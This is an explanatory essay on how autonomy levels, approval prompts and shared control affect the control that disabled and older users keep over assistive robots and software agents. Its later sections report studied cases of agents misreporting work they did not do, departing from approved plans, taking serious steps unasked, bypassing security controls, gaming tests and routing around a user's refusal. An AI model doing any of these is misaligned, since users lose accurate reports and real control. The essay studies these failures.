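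Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, developed a scale for robots. It also has ten points and runs from direct human control to full autonomy, but a robot's place on it depends on whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, the planning and the acting. FakhrHosseini, Lee and Coughlin (2019) adapted this approach to the homes of older adults. In Burzagli's summary of their framework, they ask at which stage the machine is autonomous and sort the arrangements into four bands:

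- no autonomy, where the person acts herself or operates the machine remotely;
- low autonomy, where the machine assists with remote operation, carries out a batch of steps that a person has planned, or supports her decisions;
- high autonomy, where person and machine share control and either may take the initiative;
- full autonomy, which includes executive control, where the person names a goal and the machine does the rest, and supervisory control, where the machine does everything while a person watches and can step in.

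The timer, which carries out a plan that people made, belongs in the low band here, although it reached level 8 on the older scale. The top band includes a robot that a person watches continuously and can stop at any moment, which a family who read "full autonomy" on the box would probably not expect.

*Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, defines the top of the scale differently again. It records separately who does a robot's sensing and who decides how it moves, speaks or shows expressions. It counts a robot as fully autonomous if the robot handles every action in a task, even if a human chose the task, such as fetching food or cleaning.

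These disagreements affect what studies can show. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed how researchers use the word "autonomy" and found six forms of it. Three concern the roles of human and robot while the robot is running, and two concern how the robot expresses autonomy, mentally or physically. The sixth concerns how much people determined before the robot started, which is close to the difference between automation and machine autonomy. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers who define autonomy precisely have mostly used a single scale of human involvement, which is too narrow. For example, people who hesitate to approach an autonomous robot may dislike losing control or may feel threatened by its intelligence, and that scale covers only the first explanation.

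### More machine autonomy without less control

Feeding robots provide some evidence against another implication of a single scale, that whatever the machine gains, the human loses. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed comments from people who had tried two of these robots. With the first, the user wears glasses containing a motion sensor and a microphone that picks up the vibrations of chewing and speech. The system uses these signals to estimate whether she is ready for another bite, and pauses or advances the spoon. The arm follows a preset path to her mouth, so the system decides only the timing.

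Seventeen people, two of whom had motor impairments, compared this system with one that offered a bite when they opened their mouths and one that offered a bite at fixed intervals. Gupta and colleagues call the fixed intervals "fully autonomous timing" because the user has no input, but somebody set the interval in advance, so this is automation. The robot also offers the next bite whether or not the user is still chewing. The glasses require more judgement from the machine, and the user's own behaviour sets the pace.

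In 11 of the 15 relevant responses about the glasses study, people described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to them. The second robot tracked the user's face, head and gaze, and adjusted how fast and how close the spoon came. In that study, 13 of 15 responses expressed a similar feeling, although participants had not been told which version was adapting to them. The benefit depended on the robot interpreting users' behaviour correctly. One participant complained of having to monitor the system with the glasses because it sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing.

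These results concern how people felt, and a person can feel in control of a robot she couldn't stop. Nearly all the participants had full use of their arms, and none of the 26 people who tried the second robot had a motor impairment. Most could presumably have pushed the spoon away, which a person with paralysed arms cannot do. The comparison still shows that removing commands and removing control are separate design choices.

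### Levels for actions

Assigning a single level is even harder for software agents, because one request can involve dozens of actions. In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published a scheme with five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant answers questions while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only at particular points, such as before a risky step. An observer watches and can do little more than trigger an emergency stop. Haklidir notes that the scheme also covers agents that are users of other agents.

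When the user acts as an approver, a single task can require approval for some steps and allow only a veto over others. A man whose agent files his benefits claim may have to confirm the final submission, but the agent may never ask him about earlier steps, such as which month's income to enter when his earnings vary. If he says nothing, the form isn't sent, but the agent's choice of income figure stands. If that figure is wrong, we can't tell from his role as approver whether he approved it.

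Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, avoid this problem by assigning authority to each action. Their three tiers are actions an agent may take without review, actions it may only propose until a human approves, and actions it may never take. In their example, software that coordinates hospital discharges may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never change a standing medication order. There is no veto tier, so actions that need human review wait for explicit approval. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners on the scheme but have not yet tested it on a working system.

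This would mean the painkiller dispenser could count tablets unsupervised, would need the woman's approval for each dose, and could never exceed four doses a day. That describes her position more fully than "level 5" would.

Numbered levels are still useful as a shared vocabulary. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reports that critics faulted Sheridan and Verplank's levels for not guiding designers, which the levels were never meant to do. SAE International, the engineering organisation that defines the levels of driving automation, presents them as a common framework for design, customer education and regulation. It also stresses that the driver's role changes from one level to the next, so the levels help tell drivers what they must still do. Someone buying a medication dispenser needs the same kind of information, above all whether the drug will come out if she does nothing.

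A scale can also make vague wishes easier to compare. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study, used the ten levels to sort what people in different industries wanted. Expectations varied widely, and care workers expected the least autonomy on average. One of them wanted a robot to take an order, report back and wait for the next order. Other participants wanted it to think for itself but leave them the final say, which the study places at level 5. The interviews covered workers but not the people they care for, who might choose differently. A woman with a dispenser could use the same levels to set a limit for each drug, such as level 7 for her vitamins and level 5 for the opioid.

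## How much control do users want to keep?

Someone can keep different amounts of control over different drugs, for example by letting her dispenser release vitamins by itself but requiring her approval before every opioid. Research on how much control people want has mostly studied robot arms for people who cannot use their own. An early trial gave designers of the robot arms reason to doubt their common assumption that users will prefer whichever mode gets a task done faster or with less effort.

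### Less effort without more satisfaction

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports a pilot study in which ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm attached to a wheelchair. They practised picking up and placing objects for one or two hours a week over three weeks. One group steered the arm by hand, and the other supervised it in an autonomous mode. By the end, the two groups needed about the same time for a task, and the autonomous mode took significantly less effort. However, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) notes that average satisfaction was higher for steering by hand.

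One possible reason is that steering gave people a skill to improve. Over the three weeks, the steering group cut both its average time and the number of commands it needed, while the autonomous group mainly became more consistent. But with only ten people split between the two modes, one or two contented users could have produced the difference.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, each tried several modes of a robot that fed them pieces of apple, strawberry and melon with a fork. Users always chose the fruit. In the low-autonomy mode, they also chose whether the fork went into the fruit straight or at a tilt, when it came to their mouth, and at what angle it offered the bite. In the other modes, the robot took over one of these three decisions. The researchers also staged errors in the robot's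 part of the work, which it corrected on its next try.

Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the modes. They agreed that the low-autonomy mode took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier, but letting the robot make just one of the three decisions did not reduce that effort. Eight more people with impairments, who watched videos of an actor using the robot, also showed no significant preference, though a real preference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

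The participants' comments are more informative. One man with quadriplegia wanted to give a single command and then control only the robot's speed. Another wanted it to work autonomously until it failed to pick something up, and then ask him what to do. One participant already had a robot arm with no autonomous functions, and said that steering a piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes. The trials in the study took a minute and a half on average. Even the low-autonomy robot therefore did most of the work, and no participant was choosing between it and a robot with no autonomous functions.

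The six participants with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort than the four with milder ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who can do more for themselves expect more from a robot. Participants said they would accept failed pick-ups about 30 per cent of the time and mistakes in bringing food to the mouth about 25 per cent of the time. Nobody noticed the staged timing error, in which the fork arrived five seconds late.

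### Blending two commands

In these experiments, person and robot divided a task between them or one of them did nearly all of it. Under shared control, both steer the same device at the same moment. Collier and colleagues combined the two commands with a formula that many such systems use:

*a*(output) = α·*a*(robot) + (1 − α)·*a*(user)

Here *a*(user) is the movement the person asks for with a joystick, *a*(robot) is the movement the computer would make, and *a*(output) is what the arm does. The number α sets the computer's share, from 0, where the person steers alone, to 1, where the computer chooses the direction.

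Suppose a user pushes the joystick straight ahead while the computer would send the arm 40 degrees to the left at the same speed. The arm heads about 10 degrees left if α is 0.25, 20 degrees if α is 0.5, and about 30 degrees if α is 0.75.

In this experiment the blend affected only the direction. The joystick set the speed, and the arm moved only while the participant was pushing the joystick, so she could stop the arm by letting go even at α = 1. The computer was also told in advance which object she was meant to pick up. In a real kitchen it would have to infer this, and many systems set α according to their confidence in that inference, regardless of how much help the user would like.

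Twenty-four people took part, most of them under 31. In the first half of the experiment, they guided the arm to a small can without knowing the value of α. They then rated how far they agreed with four statements about their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its results. One statement was that the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will.

Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose, mostly between 0.25 and 0.75. The differences between 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1 were not significant. The arm's path to the can also became shorter as α rose. Across 120 rated runs, longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency (correlation 0.52).

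A correlation of that size means path length statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. It doesn't show that efficiency itself reduces the feeling of control, because raising α both shortened the path and gave the participant less control. The 120 ratings also came from only 24 people. In some runs with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the participant still rated her sense of agency above neutral, so designers don't always have to choose between efficiency and a sense of agency.

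In the second half, participants could set α themselves with a dial while picking up a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54 per cent of the 192 runs. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of the runs the participant did not move it after the run began, so these settings may not reflect a wish for an even split. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point may have influenced the result, and suspect that using the dial while steering was too demanding.

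Participants chose nearly full assistance in 20 per cent of runs and none in 5 per cent, although full assistance had left people feeling least in control in the first half. Some evidently thought the help was worth the loss of control. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people who could customise the blend chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

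Collier and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate the sense of agency while the arm is moving, without interrupting the user to ask. They propose measuring the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm takes, which is 20 degrees in the example above when α is 0.5. The idea comes from the comparator model in cognitive science, which holds that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected. Larger angles tended to accompany low ratings.

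A system could use this measurement to reduce its assistance when the user starts to feel pushed aside. A system could also misuse it to take slightly more of the steering without the user feeling less in control, since most participants did not notice a difference of 0.1 in α.

### Who taught the robot?

A user can control a robot by steering it, or by teaching it beforehand and then leaving it to work. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people at an American university, all aged 18 to 34, to imagine using four versions of a household robot. Participants watched a short video of the robot and read a description of each version, but did not use a real one. They rated on a five-point scale how much control and responsibility they would have and how predictable the robot would be.

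The robot that the user steers herself has a rating of 3.365 in a statistical model of the answers. The rating falls by 0.865 if the robot acts by itself, and by 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it. When both are true, the model adds back 0.980 because the effects overlap.

| Version of the robot | Who controls it | Calculation | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by remote control | The user | 3.365 | 3.4 |
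| Works by itself after demonstrations | The user, who taught it | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| Steered by remote control | A hired professional | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer, who programmed it | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |

Participants thus minded a stranger's involvement more than they minded the robot working by itself. When someone else was in charge, it hardly mattered whether that person was steering the robot now or had programmed it earlier. Participants who said they trusted the third party gave ratings 1.25 points higher, which would put the professional's robot at 2.6, about the same as the robot the user had taught.

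Yang and colleagues conclude that users can keep a strong sense of agency when a robot acts by itself, provided they program it. The comparison with the fully autonomous robot supports this, but a score of 2.5 is still below the middle of a five-point scale. Participants also read that they could take over the robot they had taught whenever they were unhappy with it, and that the fully autonomous one might start tasks nobody had asked for. Either detail could account for part of the gap.

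The paper describes both robots as acting autonomously, but a robot that only repeats the steps its owner demonstrated is automated. It becomes autonomous to the extent that it has to work out how to apply the demonstration to a different cupboard or a new kind of jar. On this reading, participants unsurprisingly felt more in control of a robot that carried out their own decisions than of one that carried out the manufacturer's or made its own.

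Their preferences also depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the post, most favoured one of the two robots that worked by themselves. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with a sick mother while they were away, they most often wanted to steer the robot, and some preferred having a professional do it to leaving it to any program. One compared this to hiring a pet sitter. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching their own medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

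Preferences in the medicine example may depend on whether people are only imagining the situation. A healthy student may like the idea of steering a robot to the kitchen for her tablets but feel differently after an operation. A few participants did rank the user-steered robot lower because they doubted they could control it well.

### Taking over when something goes wrong

People who rely on a robot for a whole meal have to deal with failures that may never occur in a short trial. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* describes a robot that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues built with two co-researchers, both men with quadriplegia. Before the first trial at home, one of them said that the fork might miss, the food might fall, or the person eating might cough or get drawn into a conversation. He thought users could solve many of these problems if the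 robot gave them the means.

The user taps a piece of food on a picture of the plate, and the robot picks it up and brings it to her mouth. Normally it waits for her at each stage, though she can let it continue by itself. She can pause it at any time, choose from a list of next steps, or steer the arm directly, so lower levels of assistance are always available if higher ones fail.

Five people with motor impairments, aged 42 to 62, and the surviving co-researcher each ate a meal with the robot in an office, conference room or cafeteria. For the five, a typical bite took one to almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Yet users generally rated the robot above their caregivers for control over what they ate and when. Users differed in how much they could fix themselves. One man handled eight problems himself and needed a researcher once,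 while one woman handled two and needed researchers ten times. Ratings of the system's usability ranged from A+ to F, with the F coming from a man who already had his own way of feeding himself.

The co-researcher then used the robot at home for five days and ten meals. The robot could not reliably find his face in some light, and he did not want it coming near his eyes. At first he steered the fork to his mouth himself, which took many small movements. Later he found that he could change where the arm waited with the food, so that he could bring the fork to him by turning a single joint with one button.

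When the robot struggled to pick food up, he sometimes let it move the fork above the piece, then paused it and picked the food up himself. He said he would have been frustrated if it had kept trying and failing. In six of the ten meals, the robot could feed him at least 80 per cent of his bites without him steering it, and in five it picked up at least that share by itself. The other meals were possible because he could intervene.

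But he did not want to control everything. When the researchers showed him the map the arm uses to avoid obstacles and discussed letting him adjust it, he asked them to automate it completely. He also hoped to eat while working, but the robot needed too much of his attention, and he types by dictation, which he couldn't do while chewing.

This is the experience of one man, who helped design the robot and co-wrote the paper. Researchers set up the robot and stayed nearby, which caregivers would otherwise have to do. He expected caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if the preparation took too long, and he thought that reasonable, so his independence at meals would still depend on how much work the robot made for them.

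A clear way to intervene also mattered to a few users of the feeding glasses that track chewing. They told Gupta and colleagues that they preferred a robot that came when they opened their mouths. One explained that to delay a bite with the glasses, they had to think of something to do that would influence the robot. Others felt they had to hold unnaturally still. People may start to control their ordinary behaviour, rather than the machine, when the machine responds to that behaviour.

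### Doing the work and having the final say

Software agents raise similar questions about errands and paperwork. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI. Each participant read nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of the task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

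Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95, and mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Across all areas, respondents chose "none" in 16 per cent of cases and "the entire amount" in 15 per cent. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting it to do more. People wanted it to do less when they worried that handing over a task would make their lives less fulfilling.

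Wheeler and colleagues argue, based on these results and written answers, that delegation has four dimensions. Execution is how much of the work the agent does, and collaboration is how involved the person stays. Leadership is how much the agent directs the activity. Authority is whether important actions remain subject to a person's approval, review or override.

The earlier example of a benefits claim shows how these can vary separately. An agent might fill in every page, which is execution, while the man finds his old payslips and answers its questions, which is collaboration. The agent leads if it decides which documents to ask for and in what order. The man keeps authority over the claim if the agent can't submit anything without his agreement. If he found the payslips but the agent submitted the form without asking, he would be closely involved but have no final say.

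The survey supports some of these distinctions more than others. After controlling for other factors, how much collaboration people thought a task needed did not predict how much of the task they wanted the agent to do, so these seem to be separate judgements. But people who wanted the agent to lead also tended to want it to do more of the work, so those two preferences are less separate.

There is less evidence about how much authority people want to keep. The survey had no question about this, so the evidence comes only from written answers by people who wanted at least some help from an agent. For example, one person would let an agent find times for an appointment but wanted to approve the booking. People explicitly kept a right to review, choose, approve or override in only 8.8 per cent of the usable answers. Many others may have taken that right for granted or not cared about it, and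 researchers could distinguish between these by asking directly.

### Whose preferences are these?

Despite their differences, the studies suggest that how much control people want depends on what they would have to do to keep it. The man who wanted to set the robot's speed was happy to let it control the fork, and the co-researcher wanted a button for his mouth but did not want to help map obstacles. A single setting for more or less autonomy would not have suited either of them.

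But few of the participants were old. Nobody in Yang's survey was over 34, and only two of Collier's 24 participants were 66 or over. The people who ate with the feeding robots in person were all 62 or younger, though some who watched Bhattacharjee's videos were older. About 90 per cent of Wheeler's respondents were under 55, and most described themselves as knowledgeable about AI. Yang and colleagues cite research linking a greater sense of control to better health and well-being in older adults, so it is more important to find out whether assistive robots strengthen or weaken that sense of control.

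These studies include almost no people with dementia, and the results may not carry over to them. Students imagined that teaching the robot would work well, but it could fail badly for a man who forgets that the stove is on. If he showed the robot how he makes an omelette, he might forget to turn off the gas, and the robot would learn to leave it on. To take over when the robot makes a mistake, a person has to notice the mistake, keep the aim of the task in mind and remember how to intervene. Someone who finds these things hard may want as much control as the co-researcher did but need a quite different way to exercise it.

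Knowing what people prefer would also not settle what a machine should be allowed to do. Their preferences can depend on where a control dial was first set, or on whether they are comparing the robot with an overworked caregiver. Preferences can also involve risks to other people. A parent has good reason to want to steer a robot that is making a snack for an allergic child, but whether this makes the child safer depends on how well the parent steers.

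## Is a person in control of actions she approves but cannot check?

A person who lets a software agent shop, bank, send messages or fill in forms inside her own accounts sees much less of its work than someone steering a robot arm, who can see where the arm is going. Her control therefore depends mostly on approving or refusing what the agent proposes.

Such an agent turns a short request into many small steps. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people this kind of agent for a week, and one of them asked for the cheapest sparkling water on a shop's website. The agent reduces the page's code to a list of buttons, links and text fields. A language model uses the list and a screenshot to choose one action, such as typing in the search box. The agent carries out the action and repeats the process on the changed page until it has put a drink in the cart.

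The researchers had instructed the agent not to complete risky steps by itself, such as paying or deleting documents, but choosing a drink did not count as risky. Several drinks shared the lowest price but had different flavours and ratings, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. A user who then approved the payment would also be approving the flavour, without knowing there were others.

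Some agents ask for approval before every action, and others ask once for a whole plan. Users can often extend one approval to the rest of a session, and in some products a second language model reviews the actions in the user's place. The prompts often contain little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?", so the user more or less has to guess what she is approving.

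### When approval amounts to control

Approval gives a person control over an action only if she knows what the agent is proposing, including what the action will do, she can refuse without consequences she can't bear, and her refusal takes effect.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) lists similar requirements for anyone who oversees an agent: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. The list, which comes from a workshop of 30 experts, leaves out the burden of refusing. An employee whose job is to check an agent is paid for that time, but a disabled person at home is not, and checking may take her much longer.

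Even skilled computer users often approve actions without knowing what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had allowed every action in advance, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

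Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests because there are so many of them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. A long run of approvals may reflect habit or tiredness rather than growing trust. Agents could ask less often, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to asking the user was often an automatic reviewer over which she had little or no control.

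Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even when checking is possible. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent's confident account of its own work can encourage this bias. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people who ask AI tools about images, cites earlier reports that new users trust these tools highly and accept their answers without checking until they learn what mistakes the tools usually make.

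Most of the evidence on fatigue from prompts comes from people who write software. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which studied trust and regret among people new to delegating tasks to agents, also recruited 20 computer science students. Disabled users may tire of prompts for the same reasons, but some face obstacles that paying more attention would not remove.

### A blind user and a screen she cannot see

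Many blind people use a screen reader, which reads an interface aloud one item at a time. An agent can spare a blind user much of this listening, but she may then learn what is on the screen only from the agent acting on it.

In Peng's field study, the agent reported that it had completed 484 tasks, but it had completed only 189 of them (39 per cent) correctly. It failed at 113, for instance by adding the "cheapest" item to the cart without first sorting the results by price. In the other 182, the request had left something open. The user might have named two airports but no travel date, or several products might have fitted the description. When the researchers went through tasks of this sort with the participants, in 95 per cent of cases the participants had not realised there was a choice.

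This is different from approval fatigue, because the participants could have listened to every word of the agent's report without learning about the other flavours.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) followed eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The researchers had built an interface that worked with screen readers and let participants review the agent's actions. Participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 programs, and the agent completed 52.5 per cent of them. It partly completed another 34 per cent, and partial completion can be harder to detect than complete failure. When asked to change a font to Arial and its size to 14, the agent sometimes changed only the font. In another case it wrongly reported that Word had no setting for custom margins.

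Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, so the success rate covers only tasks they were willing to risk giving it. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Others wanted it to describe the screen or explain the next step so they could do the task themselves.

Newer models outperform those in both studies, so agents may now make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes would be no easier for a blind user to find, and she might check less if the agent were usually right.

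Peng and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making an agent, Morae, pause when it reached a choice. At each step, Morae generates questions about the task, such as whether several products fit the request or whether a detail is missing, and answers them itself. If it finds a real choice, it collects the details of the options, stops, and presents them in a form that a screen reader can read.

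The researchers compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent, on 256 tasks. Where the user needed to make a choice, Morae succeeded in 65.6 per cent of tasks and Operator in 50.8 per cent. But where no pause was needed, Morae did worse, with 44.8 per cent against 55.5. Ten blind or low-vision people aged 28 to 55 then tried both, along with the older agent from the field study. All ten preferred Morae, and on average they made more choices that matched their preferences when using it. They also took longer with Morae, about 129 seconds for their tasks compared with 87 for Operator, mainly because they were making decisions.

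Morae still missed about 30 per cent of the points where it should have paused. When it misses one, the user is again unaware that there was a choice, because she depends on Morae both to detect choices and to alert her to them.

### A user who forgets what she approved

Suppose a woman with memory loss asks her agent to order cat food on Monday, and again on Tuesday and Wednesday. Each time, the prompt correctly states that she is about to buy twelve tins for £9, and she understands and approves it. By Wednesday she needs to know that 24 tins are already on their way, but the prompt describes only the new order. The information someone needs to judge an action may not be in the action, which *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies as a problem that agents add to older permission screens.

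She can refuse a proposal by pressing one button, but the agent may make the same proposal again. Suppose it proposes a subscription that she doesn't need and would refuse seven times out of ten. If it does so on five different days and she never remembers the earlier requests, the chance that she refuses every time is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so she will probably end up with a subscription that she would usually turn down.

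An agent could avoid this by recording her refusals and not asking about the same thing again. It could also tell her on Tuesday that she ordered cat food on Monday. An agent that keeps this record and asks less often might leave her with more control than one that asks for approval every time. Neither Peng's nor Kodandaram's study provides evidence for this, because both recruited people for their blindness, not for memory loss. Peng and colleagues mention simpler text for people with cognitive disabilities only as future work.

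### A minute for every switch press

Suppose a man with severe paralysis needs a minute for each press of his switch, including the wait for the right item to light up. His agent fills in a benefits claim and asks for approval 15 times. Approving every step would take him 15 minutes, while approving the whole session at once would take one. After careful thought, he may choose the single approval, because approving each step uses up energy he needs for other things.

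Disagreeing takes even longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three buttons, "approve", "reject" and "modify", the last of which opens an editor. *It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on speech devices, reports that entering text on them can be as slow as two words a minute. At that speed, a ten-word correction takes five minutes, and opening the editor takes another minute. Correcting a step would take the man six times as long as approving it, so he would have good reason to let small mistakes pass.

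The guide also recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't respond. This prevents slow users from approving actions by default. But if the benefits office's website logs the user out after ten minutes without activity, a pause may cause the user to lose the form.

It would suit him better to approve the plan once and then answer only the most important questions, such as which month's income to enter. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a study in which 248 people used an agent for tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. Their trust in the agent and how well they performed with it depended on the quality of the plan and on the user's involvement in carrying it out. Approving a plan gives the man control only if the agent follows it.

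### When the agent goes beyond the approval

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 such cases and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure in seven groups.

| Group | Typical failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent runs on without making progress | 29.0% |
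| Adherence | It ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary | It takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It gives a wrong answer with great confidence | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | It discloses private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It passes a test without achieving the purpose | 1.9% |

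The shares measure what people post about, not how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of example failures. The users generally expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a serious step without asking, and reporting work the agent had not done.

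Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and nearly half the participants were software engineers. They may have judged some failures more serious because those failures would be hard to notice. People who had already experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but someone using her first agent does not have that experience.

An agent can also get round a refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method. When an agent is preparing a benefit claim, a man might refuse to let it read his emails but be happy for it to find his payslips in a folder. But if he refused because he didn't want to claim the benefit at all, using the payslips would defeat his purpose, even though the agent never read his emails. An agent that can't tell why he refused needs to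 ask him.

Agents also exceed their scope when nobody has refused them anything. In 498 (7.5 per cent) of the cases that Mittal and colleagues found, the agent had taken on work outside the task.

### Consent that passes from agent to agent

An AI agent may hand part of a task to another agent, which may hand it on again. Haklidir argues that the person's consent becomes less specific and less reliable with each transfer. Each agent may interpret the instruction differently from the one before it, and the later agents don't have the conversation in which the person explained what she wanted.

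In one of his examples, a resident tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot assigns the kitchen to a second robot and tells it to work with a third, which throws out expired items. Each interpretation of the instructions may be reasonable, but most people would not think they had agreed to have their belongings thrown away.

Haklidir measures this drift with a formula:

scope creep = 1 − |*C* ∩ *S*| / |*C*|

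Here *C* is the set of actions that the last machine treats as permitted, and *S* is the set that the person originally permitted. The fraction is the share of actions in *C* that she permitted.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to make a doctor's appointment, and it passes the task to another agent that deals with the clinic. The second agent assumes it may read her calendar, book a time, confirm it by message and send the clinic a list of her medicines. If she agreed to only the first three, scope creep is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. This figure weights all four actions equally, though the list of medicines reveals far more about her than the confirmation does. Deciding what her original words permitted is the difficult part of the calculation.

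Haklidir developed the theory for robots and has not tested it in experiments. He thinks the problem is less serious for software than for robots because many physical actions are irreversible. But the woman can't take back her list of medicines once the clinic has read it. His proposed default would also help her, because it bars an agent from passing on her consent unless she has specifically allowed it.

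### Speaking for someone or instead of her

People who cannot speak, or whose speech is hard to understand, may use a device that speaks what they type or select. Developers have long wanted these devices to predict whole sentences. For instance, if a woman enters "tired" and "tomorrow", the device might propose "I'm tired, could we do this tomorrow?"

A person who talks through a speech device can check a proposed sentence better than a blind shopper can check a cart, because she knows what she means and can read or hear the sentence before the device speaks it. Refusing the sentence is harder. At two words a minute, she would need five minutes to produce ten words of her own, and by then the conversation would have moved on, so she may accept a sentence that is only roughly right.

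The machine speaks for a person when the sentence says what she wants to say and she had a real chance to use other words. She need not have composed it herself, just as someone can mean every word of a letter that a friend drafted. The machine speaks instead of her when it determines what she says, either because she did not choose the sentence or because every alternative would come too late. Whether an alternative would come too late depends partly on the other people in the room, who can wait and make it easier for her to refuse a suggestion.

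*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes agency in such conversations as taking part on time, keeping authorship of one's words and remaining recognisable as oneself. These aims can conflict. The paper cites research in which people using speech devices accepted less agency to make a joke while it was still funny. Someone could reasonably make that trade at dinner but refuse it when a doctor asks whether she agrees to an operation, because the doctor can usually wait five minutes for her own words.

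A device can also change how someone speaks even if she would approve every sentence it produces. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a first-person account of a speech device with a personalised language model. The author had left slang and dark humour out of the personalisation data, and found that this self-censorship made the result less authentic and limited free expression. A user of such a device might find each suggestion acceptable and realise only after months that she had stopped swearing. *It's Complicated* suggests that users could review logs of their conversations and rate how accurate the sentences were and how much agency they themselves had kept.

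### Keeping the agent and adding other checks

Denying an agent to people who can't check it would make them less independent. In follow-up sessions, the four participants in Peng's field study completed 40 per cent of tasks with the agent and 25 per cent with a screen reader alone. They were also about five times faster with the agent, taking 42 seconds per task instead of 217. The sample is small, but participants would not have finished some tasks without the agent, even though it was unreliable.

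*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) defends users' right to act through agents. It compares an agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, and argues that blocking the representative blocks the patient's own authority. The paper mainly criticises websites that shut out all agents, and its argument protects an agent only while the agent stays within the scope its user authorised, a limit the paper also finds in the law of agency. A blind user may be unable to tell whether her agent has stayed within that scope. But she already depends on people she can't check, such as a neighbour who reads her bank letters aloud. Her difficulty in checking is a reason to find checks that don't depend on her sight, and the same applies to the woman's memory and the man's speed.

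A spending limit is one such check. If the woman with memory loss sets a limit of £40 a week with her bank, and the agent has no power to change it, the bank will refuse to pay for a fifth order of cat food that week even if she approves it. The limit works best when the bank enforces it, because an agent that misreads her instructions could also misread a limit written into them. It doesn't stop the agent from sending a message to the wrong person or entering a false figure on a benefits form.

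A delay gives people time to change their minds. If a transfer waits for a day, the man with the switch can cancel it without racing a timer. A delay does little for the woman who forgets unless someone reminds her that the transfer is waiting. A delay can also do harm, for example if a claim is due by midnight.

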